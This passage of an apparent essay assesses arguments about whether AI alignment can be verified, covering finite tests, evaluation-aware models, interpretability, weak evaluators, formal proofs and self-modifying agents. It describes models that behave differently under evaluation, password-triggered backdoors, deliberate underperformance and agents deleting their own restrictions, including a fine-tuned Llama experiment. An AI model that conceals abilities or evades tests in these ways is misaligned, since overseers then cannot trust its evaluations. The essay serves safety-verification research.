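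The argument also draws on a puzzle from Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes the puzzle as a sceptical challenge to the idea that there are facts about what expressions mean. It seems less of a threat here, because a network with fixed weights computes one definite function from inputs to output probabilities, even if that function is hard to put into words.

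The closest published reply, in *You Are What You Eat* (2025), seems to address a more general criticism, that understanding how training data shape a model is intractable. The paper argues that interpretability is clearly possible because sparse autoencoders, a simple technique for picking out recurring patterns in a network's activity, have found rich structure in large language models. It leaves open how far interpretability can go, and concedes that the degree of understanding needed for safety may be intractable.

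### Agarwal's theorem about finite tests

Agarwal's Theorem 2 is not a claim about probabilities, so it avoids the problem with counting. Like Theorem 1, it supports what Agarwal calls a trilemma (no checker can be sound, complete and tractable at once), but its proof is based on finite evidence instead of computational hardness.

This wording dates from the second version of the paper, in May 2026. The first version, Agarwal's *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification* (2026), used "generality" where the second uses "completeness". Generality required both that the checker certify every aligned system and that its certificates cover every possible input. The new wording is better because a developer can give up one demand and keep the other. A checker that rejects many safe systems may still issue certificates that hold for every input.

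The proof of Theorem 2 is short:

1. A tractable checker has limited time, so it can query the system on only finitely many inputs.
2. By Assumption 2, some aligned system and some misaligned system give the same outputs on all those inputs.
3. The checker receives the same answers from both, so it must give both the same verdict.
4. If it certifies them, it has certified a misaligned system and isn't sound. If it refuses them, it has refused an aligned system and isn't complete.

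The theorem therefore implies that a sound checker must be incomplete, but it doesn't rule out soundness. For each finite set of tests, there is at least one aligned system that a sound checker must reject, though this need not be the system under review.

Assumption 2 is also too weak. It requires only that the two systems have different alignment scores, but step 2 needs the scores to fall on opposite sides of the pass mark. If the pass mark is 0.9, two systems that score 0.95 and 0.99 satisfy the assumption, and a sound checker can certify both. It is easy to repair the assumption by adding the stronger condition, but one then has to show that this condition holds.

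Agarwal illustrates the theorem with a system that has one parameter, θ. Given a number x, the system outputs 1 if x is greater than θ and 0 otherwise, and it counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Suppose a checker queries the system at 0.04 and 0.06 and gets the answers 0 and 1. Then θ could be 0.045, which would make the system aligned, or 0.055, which would not, and the checker can't tell which from these answers.

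But the checker chose its queries badly. If it queries x = 0.05 and gets a 1, then θ is below 0.05 and the system is aligned. If it gets a 0, then θ is 0.05 or more, so the system is misaligned unless θ is exactly 0.05. Agarwal's theorem still holds, since no finite set of queries can separate a θ of exactly 0.05 from every value slightly above it. But with this one query, the checker can be sound by rejecting every system that returns 0, and it then rejects only one aligned system out of a continuum. On a real computer, which stores numbers to finite precision, the checker can avoid even that error by querying the next number above 0.05 that the machine can represent, because the answer there is 1 exactly when the system is aligned.

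Agarwal also states that n queries leave a gap of 1/(2(n + 1)), which would be 0.005 after 99 queries. This is right if someone can place the boundary between aligned and misaligned after seeing the queries. The n queries cut the range from 0 to 1 into n + 1 pieces, and the longest is at least 1/(n + 1) wide. A boundary in the middle of that piece has an unexplored stretch of at least 1/(2(n + 1)) on each side. The example doesn't meet this condition, because the boundary is fixed at 0.05 from the start and the checker knows it.

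The example is also very easy for a checker that can read the system directly, because the entire system is one number. The checker only has to compare that number with 0.05, so it is sound, complete and about as tractable as a checker can be. Agarwal's first version defines a checker as a procedure that takes the system itself as input, and the text introducing the finite-evidence argument mentions statistics of the weights as well as queries, but the proof counts only queries. Reading every weight of a network takes time proportional to the number of weights, so the tractability requirement doesn't rule it out.

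The limits of finite testing matter much more when nobody knows where to look. A model might behave badly only when its prompt contains one particular password of 20 keyboard characters. There are about 3.6 × 10^39 such passwords, and a wrong guess reveals almost nothing about the right one, so a tester who sees only outputs has no realistic chance of finding it. Ordinary users won't stumble on it either, so the danger comes from someone who knows the password, or from a trigger that nobody chose but that turns up in deployment.

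Training can accidentally produce milder divergences. Agarwal cites an experiment with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level, and the agents learned to run to the end. They looked exactly like agents that had learned to fetch the coin until the experimenters moved it.

The first version uses this experiment to support a bolder argument, which fails. Swapping two neurons in a layer, and rewiring the next layer to match, changes a network's internals but none of its outputs. A layer with d neurons has at least d! such rearrangements. Agarwal argued that two networks related in this way could still differ in how well aligned they are, so a sound checker, which must treat them alike, would misjudge one of them. But two such networks agree on every possible input, so they behave identically in every deployment.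 The CoinRun agents agreed with coin-fetching agents only in training. The first version also requires alignment to depend only on the function a network computes, which means that two networks computing the same function must be equally aligned. Only the finite-evidence argument is left to support the claim about testing.

### Systems that can tell a test from real use

Random sampling partly gets around the problem of not knowing where to look. If testers draw inputs at random from real use, a long run without failures puts a statistical upper bound on the failure rate. This assumes that the system responds to an input the same way in testing as in real use, but current frontier models often detect tests.

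*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) formalises this possibility. An evaluation regime is a finite testing protocol, such as a benchmark or a red-team exercise, together with all the interaction histories it can produce. A policy gives the probability of each action, given the history so far and any other information the system has. The policy is evaluation-aware if it depends on a signal that correlates with the regime, such as a phrase in the instructions or the style of the questions. This definition doesn't require any intention to deceive, so it also covers a model that has become over-reliant on the format of its tests.

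For a given system and regime, the indistinguishability set contains every hypothesis about the system that predicts the same probabilities for the test data. Santos-Grueiro's theorem assumes that the evaluator sees behaviour only on a finite set of histories, that the hypotheses include some whose policies respond to the signal, and that two of the hypotheses agree on every tested history but diverge on others. Under these assumptions, no behavioural test within the regime can identify which of the two is true.

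The proof depends almost entirely on the last assumption, which already supplies a pair that the tests can't separate. It would hold without evaluation awareness, but awareness changes the value of more testing. A larger random sample gives a more precise estimate of an ordinary system's failure rate, but if a system responds to signs of a test, a larger sample with the same signs only gives a more precise estimate of how it behaves when those signs are present.

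The theorem also sets a higher standard than a safety case needs. Under the theorem, a hypothesis is verifiable only if no other hypothesis predicts the same data. But an evaluator doesn't need to rule out rival hypotheses if all of them are safe. The theorem undermines a safety case only if the indistinguishability set contains an unsafe hypothesis that the evaluator has no good reason to dismiss. This again raises Goodman's question of which alternatives deserve attention.

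Santos-Grueiro illustrates the mechanism with a simulated agent that crosses a ten-by-ten grid containing lava. Guardrails always surround the safe bridge in the evaluation layouts, but only half the time in deployment. One agent avoids lava regardless, while another takes a risky shortcut when it sees too few guardrails. Over 100,000 evaluation episodes each, the first failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In deployment, the failure rates were 0.024% and 48.381%. No amount of further testing with guardrails would have exposed the second agent, though a few layouts without them would have. But the evaluator must think of removing the guardrails, and a more complicated system might rely on a cue nobody has thought of.

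A system's behaviour can't differ between testing and deployment if nothing it observes carries any information about which setting it is in. Santos-Grueiro bounds the difference when its observations do carry some. Let V be the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any set of actions, and let I be the information, in nats, that the system's observations carry about which setting it is in, when both are equally likely. Then V is at most √(2I). So an evaluator can limit how far the system departs from its tested behaviour by making tests more realistic.

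The bound is too loose to be much use for rare catastrophes. Using it to guarantee that no action's probability in deployment exceeds its probability in testing by more than 10^-6 would require the value of I to be at most 5 × 10^-13 nats, and it is hard to see how anyone could confirm a figure that small. Realistic tests still help, and the true difference in probability may be far below the bound.

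To show that such policies exist in language models, Santos-Grueiro produced a version of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weights model, that gives one harmless label when its instructions indicate an evaluation and another when they indicate deployment. On new prompts with the exact signals it had learned, the model chose the intended label 100% of the time in both settings. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the signals but kept their meaning, it chose the intended label in 15.9% of 2,880 cases.

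| What the reworded signal indicated | Evaluation label | Deployment label | No valid label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 458 | 0 | 982 |
| Deployment | 501 | 1 | 938 |

Santos-Grueiro calls the difference of about 0.84 a "policy risk gap" and takes it to mean that in about 84% of cases the model chose a different policy from the one it showed under explicit evaluation. The counts don't support this reading. The model gave no valid label two-thirds of the time, and the 15.9% pools both kinds of signal. When the reworded signal indicated an evaluation, the model gave the right label 31.8% of the time and never gave the deployment label. The experiment does establish that a model can score perfectly under a fixed signal and follow a quite different policy under another. This switch depended on exact wording, so an evaluator who varied the instructions would soon have noticed something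 odd. A more capable system could rely on cues that depend less on wording.

The demonstration is also meant to answer the objection that training favours simple policies and so would rarely produce one with a switch in it. It does so only partly, because it shows that ordinary training can produce such a policy when someone sets out to create one, but not how often this happens when nobody is trying.

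Santos-Grueiro argues that testing is still useful despite the theorem, since tests can find failures and filter out clearly inadequate systems. Benchmarks remain valid estimates of performance within the regime they cover, but it is a mistake to extend them to all behaviour. Santos-Grueiro also notes that good behaviour during a test isn't a sign of deception, since one would observe it whether or not the system was deceptive.

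### What reading the weights adds

Santos-Grueiro proposes recording the system's internal activity along with its outputs. Two hypotheses that predict the same outputs on every test may predict different internal states, in which case an evaluator can use the internal record to distinguish them. In the grid example, the careful agent doesn't need an internal measure of how many guardrails are in view, but the other agent does. An evaluator who found such a measure controlling the agent's route would have reason to test the agent without guardrails. Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that access to internal activity solves the problem in general, or that existing tools are good enough for firm guarantees.

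A network's weights contain more information than any record of its activity. Two networks that give different outputs for even one input must have different weights, so the complete set of weights determines which function a network computes, including on inputs that no one will ever test. In this sense, an evaluator who has the weights faces no grue problem. If Arvan's truthful model and its treacherous double are networks with fixed weights, their weights differ. A model also can't act on a date unless the date, or some sign of it, is in its input.

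The difficulty is then working out what the weights imply, which is the computational problem behind Agarwal's Theorem 1. A proof about the weights, like the ones for the collision-avoidance networks, covers every input within its stated range. It doesn't extrapolate from tested inputs to untested ones, so underdetermination doesn't apply to it.

The largest models are still out of reach of such proofs, so researchers use interpretability tools instead, which again require them to generalise from a finite set of examples. Suppose a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity, flags every example of deception that the researchers collected. That result is consistent with the probe detecting deception in general, but also with it detecting only the kinds in the collection. This part of Arvan's case against interpretability survives. The tools can also find meaningless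 patterns. Some standard methods give plausible-looking explanations even of networks with random weights, so researchers need to check that they don't get similar explanations from a network that has learned nothing.

Agarwal's first version describes an ideal tool that would give the same reading for two networks that differ only in the order of their neurons, and different readings for any two networks that differ in alignment. Agarwal considers the first condition within reach and equates the second with the problem of interpretability. A tool can meet both conditions only if reordering neurons never changes how aligned a network is. This is true, but Agarwal denies it elsewhere in that version.

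A tool could fall well short of that ideal and still be useful. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a forum post, suggests that networks may separate into levels, as physical systems do, so that researchers could understand high-level processes without tracing every low-level one. It adds that this separation may be hard to prove, but that a safety technique based on unproven assumptions is still a win if it leads to safety. That is a fair defence of the research, but in a safety case the unproven assumption becomes a premise that needs evidence.

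Even a complete understanding of the weights would not be enough to predict an agent's next action, which also depends on what its tools return and what it has stored in memory. If developers retrain the model, the evaluator has to explain the new weights.

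## Whether a weaker evaluator can certify a stronger system

Tests and interpretability tools do not rule out every unsafe alternative, so a safety case needs another way to rule out the rest. According to the capability-gap premise, an evaluator weaker than the system has no other way. The arguments for this premise concern what an evaluator can perceive, trust and predict. They identify real limits, but the premise is too strong as stated, because weak evaluators already certify work that they could not have produced. So far, they have done this only when they had an exact statement of what to certify.

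### Distinctions the evaluator does not draw

Mahran describes an agent, human or machine, by which inputs it treats as the same. An agent that can't tell two inputs apart must respond to both in the same way, so an evaluator that can't tell two answers apart must give them the same mark.

Mahran's worked example has twenty possible solutions to a problem, each with a final answer from 0 to 9 and reasoning that is either valid or flawed. A judge reads only the final answers, so it can distinguish only ten kinds of solution. The judge sends solutions to an examinee and accepts any reply with the same final answer as the solution it sent. Mahran calls this the echo test and proves that no other test the judge can grade reveals more about which distinctions an examinee draws.

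Suppose two examinees always reply with the same valid solution and right answer. The first can read both the reasoning and the answers it is shown, while the second can read only the answers. Both pass every time, so the judge never learns that the first can recognise flawed reasoning. A third examinee misreads every 8 as a 3. If two questions differ only in that digit but need different replies, it gives both the same reply and fails at least one. The test can therefore expose an examinee that misses a distinction the judge draws, but it can't show that an examinee draws no further distinctions. A judge who took failure as a sign of concealment would wrongly suspect the third examinee and clear the first, which is concealing an ability.

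If a second judge reads only the reasoning, the two judges together can tell all twenty solutions apart, which neither can do alone. The concealing examinee now fails on all ten flawed solutions if it keeps replying as before. But the examinee that really can't read the reasoning gives the same replies and fails on the same ten, so the judges still can't tell which examinee is pretending.

This last problem has little to do with the judges being weak. Mahran proves that if a system exactly copies the behaviour of a less perceptive one, no evaluator who sees only behaviour, even a superintelligent one, can tell them apart. The result therefore mainly supports the indistinguishability premise. It also weakens inability arguments, because a developer who infers from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability must assume that the model cooperated with the tests.

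Mahran's theory also doesn't measure capability in the usual sense. Any agent that can copy its input exactly counts as distinguishing that input from every other, even if the agent understands none of them. By this definition, a person with a text editor can perceive every difference between two programs written by a superintelligent system. The person may still be unable to work out which program is dangerous, but the theory doesn't model that limit.

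Two other methods go beyond watching the system's behaviour, and neither requires an evaluator as capable as the system. One is to add random noise to the system's weights. In an experiment that Mahran discusses, Tice and colleagues (2025) did this to language models that they had told to underperform, and the models' scores rose significantly in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark. Mahran attributes this to the noise disrupting the concealment before it destroys the underlying ability. The other method is to monitor something the system can't influence, such as a log it can't write to. If the evaluator checks all its sources of information against one another, a system that controls one of them can hide only what all the others miss.

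### The regress of evaluators

If an evaluator may be missing important distinctions, a sharper evaluator could check it, but then the sharper one would need checking too. Mahran argues that this regress never yields a secure certification, since even a finite chain ends with an evaluator nobody has certified. An agent can discover that its supervisor is sharper only when the supervisor responds differently to two inputs that look the same to the agent, and this doesn't show whether the responses are right. Gumbau Mezquita's argument that any adequate auditor would itself need auditing has the same form.

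People can test a supervisor on questions that they couldn't answer themselves, as long as they have another way of knowing the answer. Someone who inserts an error into a long proof knows that it is there, and can see whether the supervisor finds it. The test doesn't show how the supervisor would handle kinds of error that nobody thought to insert, so the evaluator must still generalise from tests. But technicians face a similar regress when they calibrate one laboratory instrument against another, and they stop when the instrument is accurate enough for its purpose. The regress rules out a sound safety case only if soundness requires certainty.

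### A limit on systems that people trust

A different argument starts from the assumption that people already trust the system. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, define three properties:

- accuracy: the system never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know"
- trust: people assume that the system is accurate, whether because of proofs, tests or both
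- human-level reasoning: the system has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution

They prove that no system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning. In its simplest form, the proof concerns a system A that always gives an answer and never behaves randomly:

1. Write a program G that asks A whether G always stops.
2. If A answers "yes", G runs forever. If A gives any other answer, G stops immediately.
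3. A "yes" would therefore be false, so an accurate A never gives it.
4. It follows that G always stops, and anyone who trusts A can prove this by the reasoning above.
5. People can therefore solve a problem that A can't.

The result also holds for systems that behave randomly. It holds for the question of whether a program ever enters a harmful state, provided that A always finishes and never enters such a state itself. It still holds if A may give probabilities that only have to be within 0.25 of the truth. In that case, some program provably stops with probability at least 0.99, but A always outputs "don't know" for it.

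G works like the program that Pérez-Acle's rulebooks can't certify, with an endless loop in place of the forbidden action. If A were retrained to handle G, someone could write a new G, just as each enlarged rulebook misses a new program. The comparison with people is new, and it shows that someone far less able than A can prove something that A can't. This doesn't make people better reasoners in general. As Panigrahy and Sharan note, a standard objection to older arguments of this kind is that people can't be certain their own reasoning is sound.

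The theorem has limited bearing on safety cases. It assumes that A is trusted, so it leaves open whether a safety case can justify that trust. It also doesn't rule out a trusted, accurate system that is superintelligent in the ordinary sense, because a system can exceed the best experts across nearly all intellectual work and still decline to answer a question about G. An earlier version of the paper called accuracy "safety", but an accurate system can still be dangerous, for example by giving someone a correct recipe for a poison. The result matters most for the deference arguments that Clymer and colleagues describe, in which AI advisers judge whether a system is safe, because an adviser that never errs will have to say "don't know" about some safe programs.

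### Predicting a smarter agent

If a chess novice could predict every move a grandmaster would make, the novice could make those moves and play just as well. Several writers have concluded from similar reasoning that people can't know what a superintelligent system will do, or can't control it. The historian of technology George Dyson has proposed as a law that any system simple enough to understand is too simple to behave intelligently.

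Rudnick (2019) applies a version of this argument to control in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*. A superintelligent system is by definition more intelligent than every human. Rudnick assumes that anything able to limit such a system must be at least as intelligent as the system. A human who could limit it would therefore be at least as intelligent as something more intelligent than every human, which is a contradiction.

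The argument is valid, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption. Rudnick considers an apparent counterexample, the fungus *Ophiocordyceps*, which takes over an ant's muscles and makes it bite a leaf high in a tree, where the fungus can spread. Rudnick replies that the assumption covers only superintelligent systems, and supports it by comparing control to a game of chess against AlphaZero, a program that no human can beat in a fair match. Rudnick grants that a person might win with days to prepare each move while AlphaZero had only minutes, but counts this as cheating. Rudnick also says that the only rules in the world at large are the laws of physics. But those laws allow a developer to spend days on each decision and give the system only minutes, which is the same advantage Rudnick counts as cheating in chess.

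Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a more careful argument, which is about prediction, in an essay for a contest on AI risk run by the funder Open Philanthropy. It has two premises:

1. No intelligent system can predict with certainty the result of its own deliberation before it deliberates.
2. If there were an algorithm that predicted whether a sufficiently intelligent system would be safe, the system could use it to predict the results of its own deliberation on matters that affect safety.

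Together the premises imply that no such algorithm exists. The second premise rests on the claims that a useful safety algorithm would have to be simpler than the system it applies to, and that an intelligent system can use any method sufficiently simpler than itself. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that a complicated but unintelligent algorithm would avoid the problem, though they doubt one exists.

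They also concede that the argument doesn't apply to probabilistic predictions. People can often predict their own choices with reasonable confidence, for example that they won't have ice cream for dinner. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that probabilistic predictions about AI would need provable error margins, which nobody can yet supply. They also cite a 1970 theorem that they take to show that a controller must contain a model of what it controls, and they worry that a model of a superintelligent system would be as dangerous as the system itself. However, a controller needs to model only what affects the outcome it controls. A thermostat, for example, can keep a room warm without modeling what the people in it are thinking.

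The second premise doesn't distinguish predicting a choice from predicting that the choice will stay within certain bounds. A chess programmer usually can't predict the program's moves, but can prove from its code that every move will be legal. Even if the program could use that proof, it would still have to search for its best move. Likewise, a system in a secure sandbox might be able to predict that it won't send an email tonight, but nothing else about what it will decide. The argument is more convincing when a system could cause harm and the evaluator relies on it to choose not to. It is therefore a stronger objection to trustworthiness arguments than to inability or control arguments.

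### Knowing the result without knowing the moves

Another, more direct reply to the arguments from prediction is that the evaluator of a superintelligent system might be able to predict a good outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. Similarly, people who watch AlphaGo, a program that plays Go at a superhuman level, can't predict its next move but can be confident that it will beat a human opponent.

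Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that this reply assumes knowledge of the system's goal. If a goal is a summary of what a system tends to do, nobody can know the goal without already being able to predict the behaviour. If the system acquires its goal in training, it may acquire the wrong one, as the CoinRun agents did. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that knowing the goal would solve the problem if engineers had written it directly into the system, but don't expect anyone to build general AI that way.

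Nobody can simply assume that a superintelligent system's goal is harmless. Confidence in AlphaGo comes from the program's record and from the rules of Go, which define a win exactly, so it doesn't depend on a theory of the program's goals. A superintelligent system would have no record in the situations that matter most, and nobody has written down rules that define what counts as losing.

### Checking what one could not find

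When a claim can be stated exactly, a weak evaluator can sometimes certify the work of a much stronger system. Two mathematical results from 2026 illustrate this.

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that send each list of n complex numbers to another such list by means of polynomials. If a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is never zero, the map is reversible near every point, which means that nearby points never land in the same place. The conjecture held that such a map must be reversible everywhere, so that distant points never land in the same place either. In July 2026, mathematicians announced a counterexample in three variables. If w stands for 1 + xy, it is

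F(x, y, z) = (w³z + y²w(4 + 3xy), y + 3xw²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z).

The determinant of this map is −2 everywhere, but the map sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same output, (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone who knows school algebra can confirm the shared output by substitution. For the second point, the last coordinate of the output is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Calculating the determinant takes longer but is routine.

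Finding the map was far harder. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao explains why a brute-force search would almost certainly have failed. The determinant of a map of this degree can have about 1,300 nonconstant coefficients, all of which must be zero. A general map of degree seven in three variables has only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 for each of its three components. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked the map with the proof assistant Isabelle on 20 July, the day it was announced. They report that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work that led to the map. People can check the map without knowing how Fable found it or whether Fable was trying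 to help.

A safety case usually needs to show that a universal claim is true, whereas a counterexample can only show that one is false. Fermat's Last Theorem is a better comparison. It says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. No amount of testing could establish this, because it covers infinitely many cases, but a finite proof does.

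Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how hard it was for people to check Andrew Wiles's proof of the theorem. Wiles presented a version in June 1993. Two months into the review, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which took him a year to repair. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents put a simplified version of the proof into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The work took 11 days, with only occasional high-level instructions from a researcher. The result has 13 million lines and proves 29,500 intermediate theorems. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, it relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and contains no placeholders for unproved steps. In November, Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reported that 1,000 agents running a newer model had done a similar conversion in 30 hours.

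Lean's checker couldn't have discovered the proof, but it has confirmed every step, so people can know that the theorem follows from the axioms without reading the 13 million lines. For formal proofs, a checker that people can verify for themselves ends the regress of evaluators. The capability-gap premise is false in its general form, because a much weaker evaluator can rule out every alternative to a claim once it has a complete formal proof. Producing such a proof can take a lot of computation (Claude's agents wrote about six billion tokens), but the prover does that work. Interactive proofs and debate are meant to give weak evaluators a similar advantage when a full proof would be too long to check.

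### The missing statement of safety

The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, and mathematicians agreed on it long before anyone could prove it. Anthropic still ran a program to compare the theorem Claude had proved with the statement in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs, because the proof checker alone would have accepted a valid proof of a slightly different theorem.

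No library contains an agreed statement of "this system is safe". Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum deliberately leave the safe outcomes unspecified. Their examples include humanity surviving, everyone living in a permanent utopia, and the system not lying to its operators. A proof of one wouldn't establish the others, and none has an exact definition. Like Alfonseca and colleagues, Panigrahy and Sharan assume that someone has already specified what counts as harmful.

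If a developer proves only narrower claims, such as the absence of memory errors, someone still has to argue that together they make the system safe enough, and that argument is usually informal. The developer could also ask the superintelligent system for a full definition of safety and a proof that it meets the definition. A proof checker could confirm that the proof was valid even if the definition left out one way of causing a catastrophe. The evaluator would have to notice the omission, and a weaker evaluator might miss it if the definition ran to thousands of pages.

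## Proofs about systems that change themselves

Even a complete proof of safety covers only the system that was checked. If that system later rewrites its code, retrains itself or builds a successor, the proof may no longer describe what is running. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) treats an audit of an agent's current behaviour as a snapshot, because long-run safety depends on the learning process that produces the agent's later versions.

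Some agents already edit their own harness, meaning the prompts, memory, tools and workflow around a language model, while the model's weights stay fixed. Such an agent might delete a restriction that its safety case cites as evidence. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) names this risk for the agent it describes. The researchers kept all their safeguards in parts the agent couldn't modify, such as isolated sandboxes and a check that accepts only edits to the harness.

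A developer can also write a new safety case for each new version. That is practical for two updates a year but not for several an hour. At that pace, someone has to certify future versions in advance or automate the approval of each one.

### Whether safety survives the next change

Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a rule that takes a program's code and returns the code of its next version. The proof assumes that the rule's effect depends only on what the program does, not on how it is written, and that the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. It also assumes that a program that never answers anything counts as unsafe, both before and after the change. Under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next modification will preserve its safety status. This follows from Rice's theorem, because keeping the same status is a non-trivial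 property of a program's behaviour.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can take a system already known to be safe and decide whether its next version will be safe. This doesn't follow, because the paper's theorem also covers unsafe programs, and they may be the only hard cases. In the paper's example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the update makes it answer only the input 0. No updated program is safe, so the correct prediction for a system known to be safe is always "no".

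The conclusion does hold for some other update rules. Suppose a program is safe if it answers 1 to the input 0. The update produces a program that runs the old version on the input 1 and, if that run ends, answers 1. The old version can be safe whether or not it stops on the input 1, so predicting the new version's safety would require solving the halting problem. Someone may still find a proof for one system and its update rule.

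Gumbau Mezquita also claims that safety and generality conflict, arguing that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only if the system's behaviour has stopped changing, and that such a system is narrow. The first premise doesn't follow from the theorem. An agent could learn a new chess opening every night and send all its messages through a filter that removes a forbidden word. If updates can't touch the filter, a short proof shows that no version will ever send the word, although the agent's behaviour keeps changing. The proof works even if the same update rule would ruin some other program.

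The second part is a matter of definition. Gumbau Mezquita counts a system as general only if it can modify itself without restriction, so a system with fixed weights that outperformed every human expert would count as narrow. Gumbau Mezquita grants that the theorem may not apply if developers allow only a small, fixed set of modifications, though this would reduce the system's capacity for self-improvement. Certification therefore conflicts with unrestricted self-modification, which a system does not need in order to be superintelligent.

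Gumbau Mezquita's regress of supervisors uses the same theorem. The proof assumes that every supervisor can run any program and that it modifies itself in ways that could spoil its judgement. The theorem then applies to every supervisor in a finite chain, including the last. But Gumbau Mezquita gives a reason only for the first assumption. A supervisor that can run any program doesn't have to modify itself, and developers can freeze its code. A frozen supervisor would still face the limits on checking a fixed system, but its own changes would no longer add to the problem.

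Another theorem covers checkers that test a system on finitely many inputs at each stage and approve it if all the behaviour they observe is correct. For every such checker, there is a sequence of unsafe versions that it approves at every stage. Constructing the sequence requires knowing the test plan, because each version behaves well on its own round of test inputs and badly on all others. The theorem adds little to the earlier argument about finite tests, because the sequence never includes a safe version. It also doesn't cover a checker that reads the code or picks its inputs at random once the update is final.

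A simpler result in the same paper applies more directly to systems that change. An update can make a safe system unsafe by altering its answer to a single input, and a checker that never tries that input will return the same verdict before and after the update. Checking also takes time, so a new version that starts work immediately will run uncertified for a while. Developers can prevent this by stopping the system until the check is finished.

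### Proposals that depend on the gate

The other option is to approve updates one at a time with an automated gate. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) defines a gate as a procedure that always finishes and decides whether to replace a program p with a proposed program q. The paper uses a very simple score, in which a program gets 1 if it stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and 0 otherwise. The program q is an improvement if it scores higher than p.

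The first theorem is that no gate accepts every improvement and nothing else. The proof adapts the halting-problem argument. Program p scores 0. Program q runs the gate on the proposal to replace p with q, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts and 1 if it rejects, so q is an improvement exactly when the gate rejects it.

The second theorem is about a task that looks easier. The gate can read the code of the program that generates proposals, and it only has to return one improvement, if there is one, instead of evaluating every proposal. Moser and colleagues construct a generator whose first proposal outputs 0 if the gate picks it and 1 otherwise, and whose other proposals are all copies of p. If the gate picks the first proposal, that proposal is no better than p. If it picks anything else, or nothing, it has missed the only improvement.

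Moser and colleagues prove that even a randomized gate has more than a one-in-three chance of error on some proposal. Hiding the gate's code makes such a proposal harder to construct, but it still exists.

These theorems are less of a problem for a safety case than they first appear, because both require the gate to find improvements as well as avoid mistakes. They limit how much progress a perfectly reliable gate can allow, but they don't imply that it will let something dangerous through.

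The obstacle disappears if the score counts only what a program does within a fixed number of steps, T, and the gate checks a limited number of proposals, each generated within a time limit. The gate can then simulate every proposal for T steps and pick one that scores higher than p. Since this takes the gate more than T steps, a proposal that ran the gate as a subroutine would run out of time and score 0.

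However, the score within the time limit may differ from the true score. Moser and colleagues describe a sequence of updates in which this happens. With 100 tasks, the first version solves all of them, but too slowly for any to count. Each update makes the program fast at one task and unable to do another. After 50 updates, it solves 50 tasks quickly and fails the other 50. The measured score has risen from 0 to 50 while the true score has fallen from 100 to 50, and a gate that judged the measured score perfectly would have accepted every update. This happens without any attempt to fool the gate. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss. A safety test with a timeout has the same weakness if careful behaviour takes longer than careless behaviour.

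### Updates that carry their own proofs

A gate needs no time limit to avoid false approvals if it accepts an update only with a proof that a fixed, reliable checker can verify. The Gödel machine, for example, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, rewrites its own code only after finding a proof that the change will raise its expected utility. Moser and colleagues prove that under their score, any such gate misses infinitely many real improvements. An update counts as an improvement only if the old program scores 0, and if it scores 0 because it never stops, there may be no proof that it never stops.

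For a safety case, the proof needs to show only that the update preserves the safety property and leaves the gate in place. If the first version is safe and every later version comes with such a proof, all versions are safe, however many there are. A finite safety case can therefore cover a system that never stops changing. But someone must still define the safety property exactly and find the proofs. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) identify finding the proofs as the practical difficulty with Schmidhuber's design, since each change to a complex learning system requires a suitable model and proof.

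Trusting a successor is harder for the system itself than for an outside evaluator. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same proof system. The agent can't foresee every action the successor will take, so it would need to prove that any action the successor proves safe is safe. In effect, it would have to prove that its own proof system is trustworthy. By Löb's theorem (1955), a sufficiently strong proof system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. A system that could prove that conditional for every S would therefore prove every statement, including false ones. Researchers including Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares have looked for conditions under which an agent can overcome this "Löbian obstacle" and trust a successor without becoming inconsistent or overcautious.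 An outside evaluator can instead include the proof system's reliability as a premise of the safety case, just as mathematicians rely on Lean.

### How small errors add up

A gate that relies on tests instead of proofs will sometimes make mistakes. Gumbau Mezquita describes a scheme close to current industry practice: certify the system at 99.9% confidence, allow one modification, and certify it again. If this means that each update has an independent 0.1% chance of being unsafe and passing anyway, the chance that at least one unsafe update passes over 1,000 updates is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If the errors aren't independent, that chance could be anywhere from 0.1%, if they all occur together, to 100%, if exactly one always occurs.

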